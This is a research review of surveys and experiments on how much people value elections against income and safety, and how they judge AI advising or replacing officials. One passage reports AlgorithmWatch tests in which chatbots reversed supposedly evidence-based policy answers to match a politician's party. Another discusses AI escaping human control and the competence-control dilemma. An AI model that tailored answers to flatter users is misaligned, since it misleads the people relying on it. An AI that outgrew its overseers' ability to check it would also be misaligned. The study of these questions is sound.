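Suppose elections raise a country's rating by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, and extra income equal to the national average raises it by 0.6. People would then need extra income of twice the national average to make up for losing elections.

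In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (2023), Adserà, Arenas and Boix estimated how much extra income would compensate people in Brazil, France and the United States for living without elections. About 2,000 people in each country rated and chose between seven pairs of societies. Someone on an average income would need it to rise by 168% in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France. The abstract's claim that income must multiply "by at least three times" is slightly too strong for Brazil, where the figure is 2.7 times.

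The experiment offered incomes from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so nobody actually turned down a tripled income. Adserà and colleagues got that figure by extrapolating far beyond this range. Their results show that elections mattered much more than a raise of 10% or 25%, but not what people would do if offered a fortune.

The effects behind these prices look larger than those in the six-country experiment, mostly because Adserà and colleagues calculate them differently. Free elections raised the chance of choosing a society by about 40 points in France and Brazil and by more than 50 in the United States. Adserà and colleagues compare the two societies within each pair, so a society that wins 70 of 100 contests and loses 30 gets an effect of 40 points, while the method in the worked example gives 20. Halved, their figures are 20 to a little over 25 points, not far from the 14 to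 21 that Chu and colleagues found.

Adserà and colleagues also estimated each person's preferences and simulated a vote. With everything else equal, about three quarters preferred the society with elections. To win a majority, a society without elections had to offer incomes about 400% higher in Brazil and France and 500% higher in the United States. In France, though, a slight majority gave up elections for both public health insurance and rewards based on effort instead of connections. The quarter who preferred a society without elections mostly did so weakly. Some of them may actually have preferred elections, because each person's estimate rests on only fourteen ratings, and noise alone would misclassify a few supporters of elections.

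### Prices differ between countries, and between experiments

The same researchers repeated the exercise in 2025 with safety added and a much wider range of incomes (Adsera, Arenas and Boix 2026, *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*). They surveyed Argentina, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Africa, the United States and the cities of China and India, with about 2,000 respondents in most countries, 1,200 in Argentina and 800 in Singapore.

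The median price of elections was 27% of average income in urban China, 41% in Singapore and 46% in urban India. It was 67% in the Philippines, 80% in South Africa, 90% in Mexico, 119% in the United States and 170% in Argentina. (The abstract puts the American price at twice the average income, but the detailed results put it at 100% to 119%, depending on whether the researchers use ratings or choices.)

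For Americans this is a large drop, from a price of 219% in the earlier experiment to about 100% in the new one on the same ratings-based measure. Americans may have become less attached to elections in between, but the new respondents also came from a different company's panel and had other things to weigh, including safety. Prices of this kind depend on which other features are in the table, so they are better for ranking features within one experiment than for measuring what democracy is worth.

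Safety had a similar value nearly everywhere. Adsera and colleagues described safety by how often people are afraid to walk alone at night in their neighbourhood, and asked respondents how many days in 100 "rarely", "occasionally" and "frequently" meant to them. Going from frequently to rarely afraid meant 47.5 more days without fear. Each of those days was worth about 2% of average income, so the whole improvement was worth roughly 95% of an average income. It was worth more in Singapore and the United States, where each day was worth 2.5% to 3%. Argentines valued elections about twice as much as this improvement in safety. Mexicans valued the two about equally, and Americans valued safety slightly more. In India, elections were worth a little under half as much as safety, and in China and Singapore less than a third.

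The American result matches that of Chu and colleagues, who found a slight preference for safety over elections when the difference in safety was extreme. The Asian results are harder to reconcile. Chu and colleagues found that differences between countries were too small to change their conclusions, which they present as evidence against the idea that Asian publics care less about democracy. But Adsera and colleagues attribute over half of the explained variation in how much people value elections to the country they live in. The share is below a third for income and safety.

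Both experiments include India and the United States, so the choice of countries can't fully explain the different results. One possible reason is that Chu and colleagues described what replaces elections, such as a coup or hereditary rule, while Adsera and colleagues told people only that there were no free elections for the national government. An Indian city-dweller might picture a general in the first case and a competent administration in the second. People in China may also answer questions about free elections carefully, whoever asks.

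### Courts, parliaments and the press cost less

In *The value of liberal democracy*, Ferrer, Hernández and colleagues (2025) put a separate price on each of six democratic principles. These were free elections, media freedom, the freedom of opponents to demonstrate, obedience to court rulings, control by parliament, and a government that follows the law even under pressure. They surveyed 2,300 people in each of Hungary, Spain and the United Kingdom, and 1,500 in each of Israel, Poland, Portugal and Sweden. The last column of the table adds up the prices of the five principles other than elections.

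| Country | Free elections | Cheapest other principle | Sum of the five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 60% | Demonstrations, 17% | 133% |
| Hungary | 72% | Parliament, 20% | 161% |
| United Kingdom | 72% | Parliament, 22% | 147% |
| Israel | 90% | Parliament, 13% | 129% |
| Poland | 96% | Demonstrations, 28% | 207% |
| Spain | 102% | Parliament, 43% | 277% |
| Sweden | 197% | Following the law, 29% | 347% |

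According to the introduction, most respondents would give up free elections only if their income more than doubled. The average prices support this only for Spain and Sweden. In the other five countries, people would accept less than a doubling, and simulations for individual respondents give the same result. The ranking of principles is more consistent than the amounts, since elections are the most expensive principle in all seven countries.

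According to Ferrer and colleagues, a leader who removes the other five principles one at a time will meet less resistance than one who removes them together. In their simulations, a majority in many countries would accept losing one of them for about 50% more income, while giving up all five would take a larger increase than giving up elections. But the simulations calculate the increase for all five by adding up the individual effects, as in the last column. By that arithmetic, a Hungarian government that removed all five in turn and compensated people each time would end up paying the same 161%. Removing them gradually would cost less only if people got used to earlier losses or repeatedly rewarded the government for the same prosperity. Both seem plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

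### Do voters forgive a capable politician?

People who want an AI to govern usually expect it to govern well, so it matters whether people would accept less democracy in exchange for competence. The country experiments don't test this, because they don't vary the ruler's ability. The closest evidence comes from an experiment about politicians that the political scientist Kristian Frederiksen ran in five countries.

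According to the supplementary materials for *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?* (Frederiksen 2022), a computer gave each invented candidate a party, policy positions, a reputation for competence and some democratic or undemocratic behaviour, with every version equally likely. The candidates' ages, genders and professions matched the mix among real candidates in each setting.

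In Frederiksen's study, voters favoured competent candidates and punished undemocratic behaviour. They withdrew about as much support from competent candidates who broke democratic rules as from incompetent ones, though Frederiksen had expected competence to soften the punishment. A competent candidate who breaks the rules can therefore still beat an incompetent one who respects them. For example, if competence adds 12 percentage points of support and breaking the rules removes 10, the competent rule-breaker gets 52% when the incompetent candidate who respects the rules gets 50%.

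So voters can disapprove of what a capable leader does to democracy and elect the leader anyway. The finding looks solid. It held up when Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser re-ran the original analysis, rebuilt it from scratch in another programming language, and selected respondents by how long they took to complete the survey.

It is less certain that people would accept abolishing elections. Adserà and colleagues point out that experiments with candidates have mostly involved minor and sometimes ambiguous violations of democratic norms, which people may tolerate because they expect another election. Accepting rule by a competent AI that nobody could vote out would be a much bigger step than tolerating a competent minister who ignores a court ruling.

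### Emergencies

Governments usually ask for wider powers during emergencies, and seldom in exchange for a higher national income. The Asian Barometer asked people in nine countries when a government would be justified in using emergency powers "to constrain individual rights and freedoms", giving a curfew and censorship of social media as examples. It interviewed around 1,200 people per country face to face, using probability samples.

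Chu and colleagues compared answers for a security crisis caused by unrest or terrorism, an economic crisis with heavy job losses, and widespread corruption. In six countries (Australia, Mongolia, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam), people considered the security crisis the best justification. In Cambodia, Indonesia and the Philippines, they considered an economic crisis about as good a justification. On a scale from 1 (not at all justified) to 4 (very justified), the average for a security crisis was at least 2.5 in every country and close to 3 or higher in several.

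These are ordinary survey questions, so respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and "emergency" suggests powers that end when the crisis does. The survey also included questions about a pandemic like COVID-19 and about war. Those are closer to the catastrophes people worry about with AI, but Chu and colleagues left them out of their comparison because their own experiment had no matching feature.

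### What changes if the ruler is an AI

The experiments can't show whether people would like an AI ruler better than a general or an heir, because that depends on why they object to unelected rulers. They may find an AI more acceptable if they dislike generals for enriching themselves and shooting protesters, but if they object because nobody can vote a general out, the same objection applies to an AI. Respondents only had to pick a country, so the results are compatible with either reason.

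People in the experiments also choose between countries that are certain to be as the table describes, whereas a proposal to let an AI govern, or to put one body in charge of all advanced AI, comes only with a promise. The six-country results give a rough idea of how much this uncertainty matters. Going from very dangerous to very safe was worth 21 points, but a very safe country without elections was only 5 points ahead of a very dangerous one with them, so elections were worth about 16. If the promise might fail and leave the country as dangerous as before, people would need to think it had at least a 16 in 21 chance of working, or about 76%, before they gave up elections for it. The same calculation gives 6 in 21, or about 29%, for giving up checks by the legislature and courts. This method is crude because it treats percentage points as a measure of how much people care, but the gap between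 the two figures is wide.

The danger is different too. Respondents were thinking about crime and walking home at night, which they know from experience. An AI that helps someone release an engineered virus, or that escapes human control, could kill far more people, but nobody has lived through such a disaster and many people doubt the danger. The experiments don't show whether this risk would move people more than crime because the stakes are higher, or less because it is hard to picture. The disagreement over "very dangerous" and "crime rates" suggests that how the risk is described would greatly affect people's answers.

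People's ranking of democratic features seems more likely to carry over, at least when the ruler is a human who controls AI. Ferrer and colleagues and Chu and colleagues studied very different sets of countries, and both found that people are less willing to give up elections than courts or parliaments. A government with a powerful AI could keep holding elections while using the AI to monitor opponents and ignoring judges who objected. This evidence suggests it would meet less resistance than a government that cancelled the vote, even though voters may need those judges to keep the next election free.

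## Does it matter whether AI advises or decides?

Unlike in the trade-off experiments, researchers in some studies describe an AI in government and ask people how they feel about it advising or replacing politicians. Germans rated a government that takes an AI's suggestions almost as favourably as one that doesn't, and more favourably than one that leaves the decision to the AI. The British are less accepting, and many reject even an AI that only helps politicians. Both results apply only if an advisory AI stays advisory, which is harder to guarantee in a real government than in a survey.

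### An AI that draws up the EU budget

In April 2019, well before ChatGPT, Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, ran a vignette experiment with 572 members of a German volunteer panel. Each person read one of three accounts of how the European Union divides up its annual budget:

- **Politicians alone.** The EU's institutions debate, negotiate and adapt a proposal, as they do now.
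- **AI and politicians.** An AI calculates the "optimal" division within a few hours, and the Commission, Council and Parliament then debate it and can change it.
- **AI alone.** The AI makes the same calculation, the Court of Auditors checks the model, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner sign the result.

Respondents all saw the same pie chart of spending, so any difference in their answers comes from the procedure. They rated the procedure from 1 to 5 on the three kinds of legitimacy that Schmidt distinguishes, with two measures for output legitimacy.

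| | Politicians alone | AI and politicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: people like me could take part and have influence | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| Throughput: the process is fair, satisfactory and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 |
| Output: the process will achieve the budget's goals | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 |
| Output: I accept and agree with the decision | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 |

The AI alone did worse than politicians alone in every row. Adding an AI to the politicians' work made a clear difference only to input legitimacy. With fewer than 200 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference of about 0.2 points in acceptance. That is less than half the gap between politicians alone and the AI alone.

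Starke and Lünich expected people to think that AI would produce better results than politicians, and that the two together would do better still. Neither expectation held up. They conclude that people find the combined procedure as fair and effective as the existing one, but this is a weak endorsement, because respondents gave the existing system only 1.90 out of 5 for input.

The "AI alone" version still ends with two human signatures. Asked how large a role politicians played, respondents gave an average of 4.45 for the politicians' procedure, 3.41 for the combined one and 2.63 for the AI alone. They counted the signatures as some role for politicians, but the signatures didn't make the procedure acceptable. The combined version, in which elected politicians can debate and rewrite the AI's budget, did better.

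The result is also harder to interpret because the "AI alone" version both brings in a machine and cuts out Parliament, and people may have objected mainly to cutting out Parliament. To test this, the experiment would have needed a fourth group who read about a budget drawn up by human experts and signed by two officials. If respondents rated that version as poorly as the AI one, their objection would be to technocracy, meaning rule by experts chosen for competence rather than elected.

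The panel's members weren't paid, so they had little reason to click through carelessly, but 59% had a higher education and the panel isn't representative of Germany. The 2019 scores may also be out of date. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative surveys of about 1,500 people each in Switzerland, one before ChatGPT's launch and one after. Respondents in the second survey were less accepting of AI in decisions that affect them and wanted more human oversight, though the comparison can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change.

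### An AI that picks sites for wind turbines

In a larger follow-up, *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about a more local decision, choosing land for wind turbines. Their sample came from a commercial panel, with quotas for age, gender and education. In one version, an AI proposes sites using data on local acceptance and geography, and the regional authority approves them. In the other, a council of citizens makes the first selection, and the same authority approves it.

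The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy but did not differ detectably in fairness, expected results or acceptance of the decision. The gap in input legitimacy is almost the same size as in 2019, although this time the AI was compared with a citizens' council, which German planners don't routinely use. Lünich and colleagues think the gap might be smaller if the AI were compared with ordinary officials.

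Half of the respondents also read a quotation from Germany's economics minister, who called energy a weapon and linked energy security to renewable power. The quotation had no detectable effect on how acceptable they found the AI, even though people in many countries find emergency powers easiest to justify in a security crisis. But Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and Germans were already worried about gas. Respondents who read the quotation rated the part national security played in the decision at about 3.4 out of 5, and those who hadn't read it still rated it at about 2.8, so the experiment compared worried people with slightly more worried people.

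The respondents' views on wind power predicted their acceptance of the decision far better than the procedure did. The standardized coefficient was 0.63 for attitudes to wind power and less than 0.05 for the procedure. People who liked wind turbines mostly accepted the decision to build them, whoever chose the sites.

These mild reactions contrast with a representative survey, also cited by Lünich and colleagues, in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. The researchers suggest that people are more pragmatic about a concrete case than about the general idea, which seems right. The study's design probably contributes too, because each respondent saw only one procedure. Someone who would choose the citizens' council if offered both might still give either one a 3.

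The preference for humans is clearer when researchers ask directly how much say an AI should have. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024) reports three studies with British respondents, who wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred it to give advice, and found it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. They thought AI, like human experts, contributed more to good results than to citizens' say or a fair process. So they treated it roughly as an expert with less authority than a human one, and didn't want to exclude it entirely.

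People can object to AI even when it only advises. A review by Biały and colleagues found more support for AI that assists people than for AI that replaces their judgement, but it also describes exceptions. In a 2018 Pew survey, 56% of Americans found criminal risk scores unacceptable for people up for parole and 42% found them acceptable, although a score normally only informs the board that decides. In a 2024 Japanese survey on lethal weapons, respondents had no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

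### Helping members of parliament, or replacing them

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) make the clearest comparison of the two roles. In November 2024, they asked people in the United Kingdom and Japan how far they would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years, on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The statements were similar to those in an earlier German survey by König.

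| Average support | United Kingdom (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. In Britain, almost half of respondents gave the lowest score, 1, to AI that helps members of parliament, and nearly four in five gave that score to AI that decides for them. With so many 1s and an average of 1.40, at most about a tenth can have given AI that decides a supportive score of 4 or 5. In IE University's 2021 poll, by contrast, up to 31% of British respondents might have accepted giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm.

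The AI's score fell by 0.72 points in Britain but only 0.27 in Japan when its proposed role changed from help to replacement. Pickering and colleagues link this difference to Japan's longer acceptance of robots and automation. That may be right, but the wording of the two statements also differed. Only the statement about help included "better" decisions, and only the one about replacement mentioned robots. A fairer comparison would have included better decisions in both statements, and might have found a smaller gap in Britain.

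The figures also leave out about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese one, because Pickering and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped or answered "don't know" to a question used in their analysis. People without a settled view of AI in parliament were probably more likely than others to be excluded.

Two of the British results suggest that respondents understood the difference between the roles. People who trusted the government more were keener on AI that helps politicians, but no keener on AI that replaces them. This makes sense, since someone who trusts politicians would rather give them better tools than get rid of them. University graduates were more favourable than others to AI help and, once the researchers accounted for general attitudes to AI, less favourable to replacement.

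### Thinking AI could decide better without wanting it to

In the latest round of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked participants about several ways to use AI in community decisions. Support was again lower for uses in which the AI took over more of the work.

| What the AI does | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Helps people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
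| Finds common ground "whenever it might be useful" | 38.0% |
| Writes a participant's arguments | 30.6% |
| Represents a participant's arguments | 26.6% |
| Identifies common ground that becomes the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
| Attends a meeting in a participant's place | 9.5% |
| Decides on people's behalf | 3.7% |

The first and last rows come from a single question about how participants would most like their community to make decisions. The other rows come from separate questions about what people would be comfortable with or what they think AI should do, so the table is useful mainly for its general direction.

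The 36.6% who think AI could decide better than their representatives far outnumber this 3.7%, largely because the two questions offer different alternatives to AI. The first compares AI with politicians, while the second also lets participants choose to decide for themselves. People much prefer that to having anyone decide for them, and only 8.4% chose a human who decides on their behalf.

That leaves 12.1% who wanted to hand the decision over at all. About three in ten of them picked the AI, which is close to the 36.6% who think AI could do better than representatives. The match could be chance, since the group is perhaps 125 people and the margin of error is about 8 points. But it suggests that only 3.7% of people picked the AI mainly because most want to decide for themselves, and only partly because they dislike AI.

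When the Collective Intelligence Project asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group endorsed the explanation that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected, which is an argument about input legitimacy that better results wouldn't address.

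However, the people who think AI could decide better than politicians may be largely different from those who say it should never make the rules. The two shares add up to 102.4%, so as few as 2.4% of participants might hold both views. The 34.2% who didn't say "never" could include nearly everyone who rates AI above politicians. They might want an AI to make rules tomorrow, or only in some distant emergency.

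One result doesn't fit a simple division between advising and deciding. A third of participants (33.0%) would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than sit through a longer meeting in person. Such an AI still decides the case, yet almost nine times as many people accepted this as chose an AI that decides on their behalf. Some must have accepted it because the alternative was a longer meeting, but many people also seem to mind an AI less when humans have written the rules it applies.

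This evidence concerns community decisions, where people can realistically take part in person. In national government, people already delegate almost every decision, and someone who insists on having a say about the local playground may be happy to leave pensions to others. The 3.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would accept AI in national government.

The participants were mostly young internet users, who probably like AI tools more than the average person does. For example, 47.8% wanted an AI's help with decisions about local taxes and spending and 28.0% wanted a human's, but that preference might well be weaker or reversed among pensioners. The British respondents in the parliamentary survey, who matched the country by age, gender and political orientation, were much less keen on AI help. The participants' refusal to let AI make the rules is more convincing because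 they like AI, but it doesn't provide an estimate for any particular country.

### Does an adviser stay an adviser?

People who approve of AI advice assume that someone weighs it before deciding. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) discuss two ways public officials could fail to do this. They could accept a machine's advice too readily (automation bias), or follow it when it matches what they already believe (selective adherence). Automation bias would shift power towards the AI, while selective adherence would leave it with officials, who could cite the AI's advice to support decisions they had already made.

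How often officials follow an AI's recommendations can be a misleading measure of its power. Suppose an AI recommends approving or rejecting each of 1,000 grant applications, and an official working alone would have disagreed with it on 200 of them. If the official overrules it on 150 of those, the official follows the AI 85% of the time and the AI has changed 50 decisions. If the official overrules it on only 20, the rate rises to 98% and the AI has changed 180 decisions. But an official who would have disagreed on only 20 applications, and overrules the AI on all of them, also follows it 98% of the time, even though the AI has changed no decisions.

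To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what officials would have decided without the advice, and could find out by, for instance, withholding it from a random selection of decisions. The surveys and vignette experiments in this section can't show this, because they recorded citizens' responses to hypothetical procedures rather than officials' actual decisions.

An AI can also have influence that isn't reflected in how often people overrule it. In the wind-turbine scenario, the authority can reject any site the AI proposes, but it can't approve a site that isn't on the list and may never see a good one that the AI left out. Similarly, when an official asks a chatbot to summarize a policy debate, the summary determines which arguments the official reads.

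In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms in Germany and Switzerland, describes its small-scale tests of chatbots. Its researchers asked chatbots which policy position the evidence most strongly supported, and told them which German politician the answer was for. In one case, replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed the answer, even though the request repeatedly asked for an evidence-based assessment. This didn't happen every time, and the tests weren't designed to measure how often it does. When it does happen, the politician gets their own party's view back, apparently backed by evidence, which strengthens the politician rather than the AI.

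The companies that supply the chatbots could also influence policy. In 2025 the British government began winding down Redbox, an in-house assistant with more than 6,000 users, partly because departments could get Microsoft's Copilot for free. The Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch has no evidence that these companies steer policy. But if thousands of officials put similar questions to the same few systems, they may get similar answers and mistake them for a consensus.

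Citizens would find it hard to notice any of this. The respondents who read about the EU budget could rate the signatures lower because the text told them who did what. Real governments disclose less. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses AI chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts he had written in his official capacity, his ministry replied that he hadn't used any chatbots as minister.

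## How does support change when the loss of control is spelled out?

Civil servants who rely on an AI for long enough may become unable to check it, overrule it or do without it. Few polls on AI in government mention this possibility. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested the effect of mentioning it by giving people in the United Kingdom different descriptions of the same public offices. People who read only about the benefits of AI trusted the government more than people who read about human officials. People who read about the same benefits and then about a loss of control trusted the government less than either of the other groups, and about two thirds of them wanted less AI.

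### The over-competent agent

The experiment starts from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. The principal hands over a task, and the agent carries it out. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder can't watch the builder all the time, and the builder may want to finish early. The homeowner can respond by inspecting the work, hiring somebody else or refusing to pay.

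These remedies get weaker as the agent's knowledge outgrows the principal's. Wuttke and colleagues take this point from work by Abbott and colleagues on the competence-control dilemma, in which a principal wants a capable agent, but a much more capable agent is hard to supervise or override. An AI has no interest in avoiding work, but its decisions can still depart from what the government intended if its training data are biased or its goal is badly specified.

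Suppose a tax office brings in an AI because it checks returns faster than inspectors do. The inspectors can't tell why it flags one return and passes another, so they can check its work only by redoing it. The office then lays off most of the inspectors to save money, and after ten years hardly anyone is left who could redo the AI's work. The same AI also handles taxpayers' complaints, because nobody else is there to read them.

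Wuttke and colleagues call these problems assessability (whether anyone can understand the decisions), dependency (whether the government could take the task back), and contestability (whether people can challenge the result). No step in the example requires the AI to seek power, and each one looks like good management at the time. The researchers call this process "failure by success", in which quick refunds win public support, support leads to wider use, and wider use eventually makes the loss of control visible. They couldn't follow public opinion for ten years, so they told some respondents about the loss of control at the start.

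### What people read and how they answered

Wuttke and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, matched them to the UK population by age, sex and political affiliation, and registered their predictions and analysis in advance. The analysis covers 1,198 people. Each read three short stories, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail, and for each story a computer picked one of five versions at random. The tax versions were:

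- Human officials check returns by hand. They sometimes make mistakes, and refunds can take a long time.
- An AI checks returns in seconds, refunds arrive much faster and costs fall.
- The AI brings the same benefits, but the office has laid off many of its auditors. When the AI makes systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, nobody has the expertise to find the cause.
- The AI brings the same benefits, but the officials who sign its assessments have no time to read them. The AI also carries out the first review of any objection.
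- The AI brings the same benefits, but its manufacturer won't disclose its rules. Critics suspect that it favours the wealthy.

After each story, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense that people are losing control over its decisions, both from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
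| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and no effective appeal | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and secret rules | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The second row shows that an AI with no stated drawbacks made people trust the government more but feel less in control. A government that tracked only trust after introducing such a system would count it as a success and overlook that people felt less in control.

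In the other three AI versions, trust was about half a point lower than under human officials and a full point lower than with the benefits alone. The share of people who scored above the midpoint of the scale for feeling a lack of control was 45.4% under human officials and 81.6% in the dependency version. The paper also gives 45.4% as the share of people in the human version who wanted more AI. This is probably a coincidence rather than a copying error, since both figures fit the paper's other results.

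Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a loss of control wanted less AI. Judging from the overall totals, only about 9% of them wanted more, and over a fifth thought the level was just right. The meaning of these answers depends on how much AI the story already contained. Only 23% wanted more AI after reading about its benefits, half as many as in the human version, but those respondents had read about a government that already used AI on every case. Similarly, someone who wants less AI than there is in an office that can't function without it might still be happy for an AI to catch misplaced decimal points.

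### Would people mind as much if humans had done it?

The experiment compares AI with flawed human offices. Welfare applicants wait four to six weeks and sometimes suffer hardship, and judges deciding on bail are tired, biased and inconsistent. But like the EU budget experiment, it lacks a human version of the AI arrangement, such as a consulting firm that collects taxes, keeps its methods secret, reviews its own mistakes and employs the only people who know how the system works. If respondents trusted such a firm as little as the AI, they would be objecting to unaccountable power, and the AI would matter only because it makes such power more likely.

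The results for the separate stories give some reason to take this seriously. Adding the reported effects to the average for human officials in each story gives these levels of trust:

| Version | Tax | Welfare | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.31 | 2.97 | 3.26 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.72 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.69 |
| AI, benefits and no effective appeal | 2.74 | 2.77 | 2.85 |
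| AI, benefits and secret rules | 2.66 | 2.57 | 2.75 |

In the welfare story, only the warning about secret rules clearly lowered trust below the level for human officials. The other two drops, of 0.24 and 0.20 points, could be due to chance, so Wuttke and colleagues go too far for trust in this story when they describe the effects as robust in all three domains. Trust was about equally low in every story once people had read about a loss of control. The welfare drops were smaller because trust in the human officials was already lower there, perhaps because that story had them keeping poor people waiting for weeks. If so, how much people object to an out-of-control AI depends partly on how bad the present office is. All three warnings still raised the sense of lost control by at least a point in every story.

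The warnings also describe problems other than a loss of control. In the tax story, the dependency version includes actual errors, and the secret-rules version includes suspected favouritism towards the rich. A respondent could object to the errors or favouritism without caring who can inspect or replace the system. The manufacturer keeps the rules secret, so some of the lost trust may be distrust of the company that controls the AI rather than of the AI itself.

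Some of the survey statements nearly repeat the stories. One of the two trust statements is that the government can be trusted "to make quick and good decisions", and the benefits version had just described quick decisions. One of the control statements mentions "anonymous forces beyond my control", and in the tax story without an effective appeal, "an anonymous machine" makes the important decisions. Respondents may partly have been confirming that they had read the text, which would make the effects look larger than any change in their general outlook. They were also asked to imagine that their country worked this way, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted the actual British government any less.

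### People guess some of the risks by themselves

Before the main experiment, Wuttke and colleagues ran a pre-test with 301 other people to check that each warning raised the intended worry. Each warning did, but it also raised the other worries. People who read that appeals were ineffective were also much more likely to think that the government could no longer function without AI, and people who read about dependency thought it was harder to challenge the state. The experiment therefore can't show which of the three problems matters most. The nearly identical scores in the first table may mean that people treat the three as one problem.

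The pre-test also suggests why even a beneficial AI makes people feel less in control. Reading only about benefits raised agreement that the government couldn't function without AI by 0.81 points on average, although that version doesn't mention layoffs or lost expertise. The version about secret rules raised it only slightly more, by 0.84 points. Respondents seem to have inferred that an office which processes everything by AI will come to need it. Wuttke and colleagues suggest instead that an impersonal machine may feel alien however well it works. These explanations could both be true, but a government could ease a worry about dependency by keeping trained staff and practising without the AI, which wouldn't make the machine feel less alien.

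The experiment doesn't include a version with such safeguards, so it can't show whether they would restore support. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026) came closer to a real encounter by having 43 people use a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person played part of the machine's role. Some participants dealt with an AI alone, some with an AI under human supervision and some with a human advised by an AI. Their ratings didn't differ significantly, but with so few people the study could have missed even fairly large differences. In interviews, participants said they wanted human oversight to be real rather than symbolic, and wanted to talk to someone before a decision and again afterwards if they needed to appeal. This fits the British finding that a signature from an official who hasn't read the file doesn't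 reassure people.

It is unknown how long the effects last, because respondents answered immediately after each story and the survey took a median of six and a half minutes. Outside the survey, opponents of AI in government could repeat the warning for months while supporters responded. People who had received fast refunds for five years might also dismiss a warning that worries them on a first reading. "Failure by success" assumes that wider use will make people more aware of the risks, but this is still only a prediction.

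All three tasks are also administrative, with the AI applying rules that somebody else made. The experiment doesn't measure how people would react to losing control of an AI that writes the rules. That would be a larger loss, so the reaction would probably be at least as strong. At a minimum, the results are a reason to distrust polls that present only the arguments for an AI lawmaker, as the Heartland questions did.

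### What the word "AI" does by itself

*Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a simpler experiment in Germany, which shows how people react to AI when told nothing about its benefits or dangers. In February 2025, 1,850 people answered questions about taking part in online discussions of public issues. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarizing contributions or detecting areas of agreement, three done by "human moderators" and three by "AI tools". The descriptions of each task were otherwise almost identical.

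When humans did the work, 47.4% were willing to take part, compared with 40.0% when an AI did. The share who expected a good discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Among 761 people who had firmly ruled out taking part at least once, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. (An OpenAI model sorted these written answers into categories.)

This penalty is small compared with the effects in the British experiment. Willingness fell by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. In Britain, the benefits text raised trust by 0.36 standard deviations, and the dependency warning raised the sense of lost control by 0.89. The comparison is rough because the countries and questions differ, but it suggests that people react much more to what they read about an AI system than to the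 fact that it is an AI.

Willingness also depended on people's views of AI. Those who saw large benefits in it were at least about as willing to join an AI-run discussion as a human-run one, while those who saw serious risks were much less willing. General attitudes to technology made no difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), reported that people were especially reluctant to let AI summarize and organize arguments, but rated it about as highly as humans at checking facts. A moderator who sums up a debate has some influence over its outcome, so this reluctance may reflect a worry about control, though the study didn't test that.

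Nobody in this experiment used an AI moderator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that in a study by Tessler and colleagues, participants in AI-assisted discussions sometimes preferred the AI's output to a human's. Those participants had already agreed to take part, so they probably included few people whom the AI would have put off. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether sceptics would change their minds after trying an AI moderator.

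### Do preferences survive a different question?

The AI Policy Institute polled likely US voters to test whether support for regulating advanced AI depends on wording. Across the eight questions it reports on federal oversight, between 59% and 78% chose or supported the stricter option. The lowest figure, 59%, was for having government experts test models for national security risks, after respondents were warned that this could give the government too much influence over private companies. The highest, 78%, was for mandatory safety standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

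This range is reassuring, but it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of wording, because the eight questions describe different policies, not one policy with and without its drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute says it split its sample for several topics. However, the full question list in its *AI Toplines* (2026) marks the questions that only some voters answered, such as the one about their choice in 2024, but not the five oversight questions that offer two approaches. The same voters apparently answered those five one after another, and having just chosen a required safety review, they may have wanted to stay consistent.

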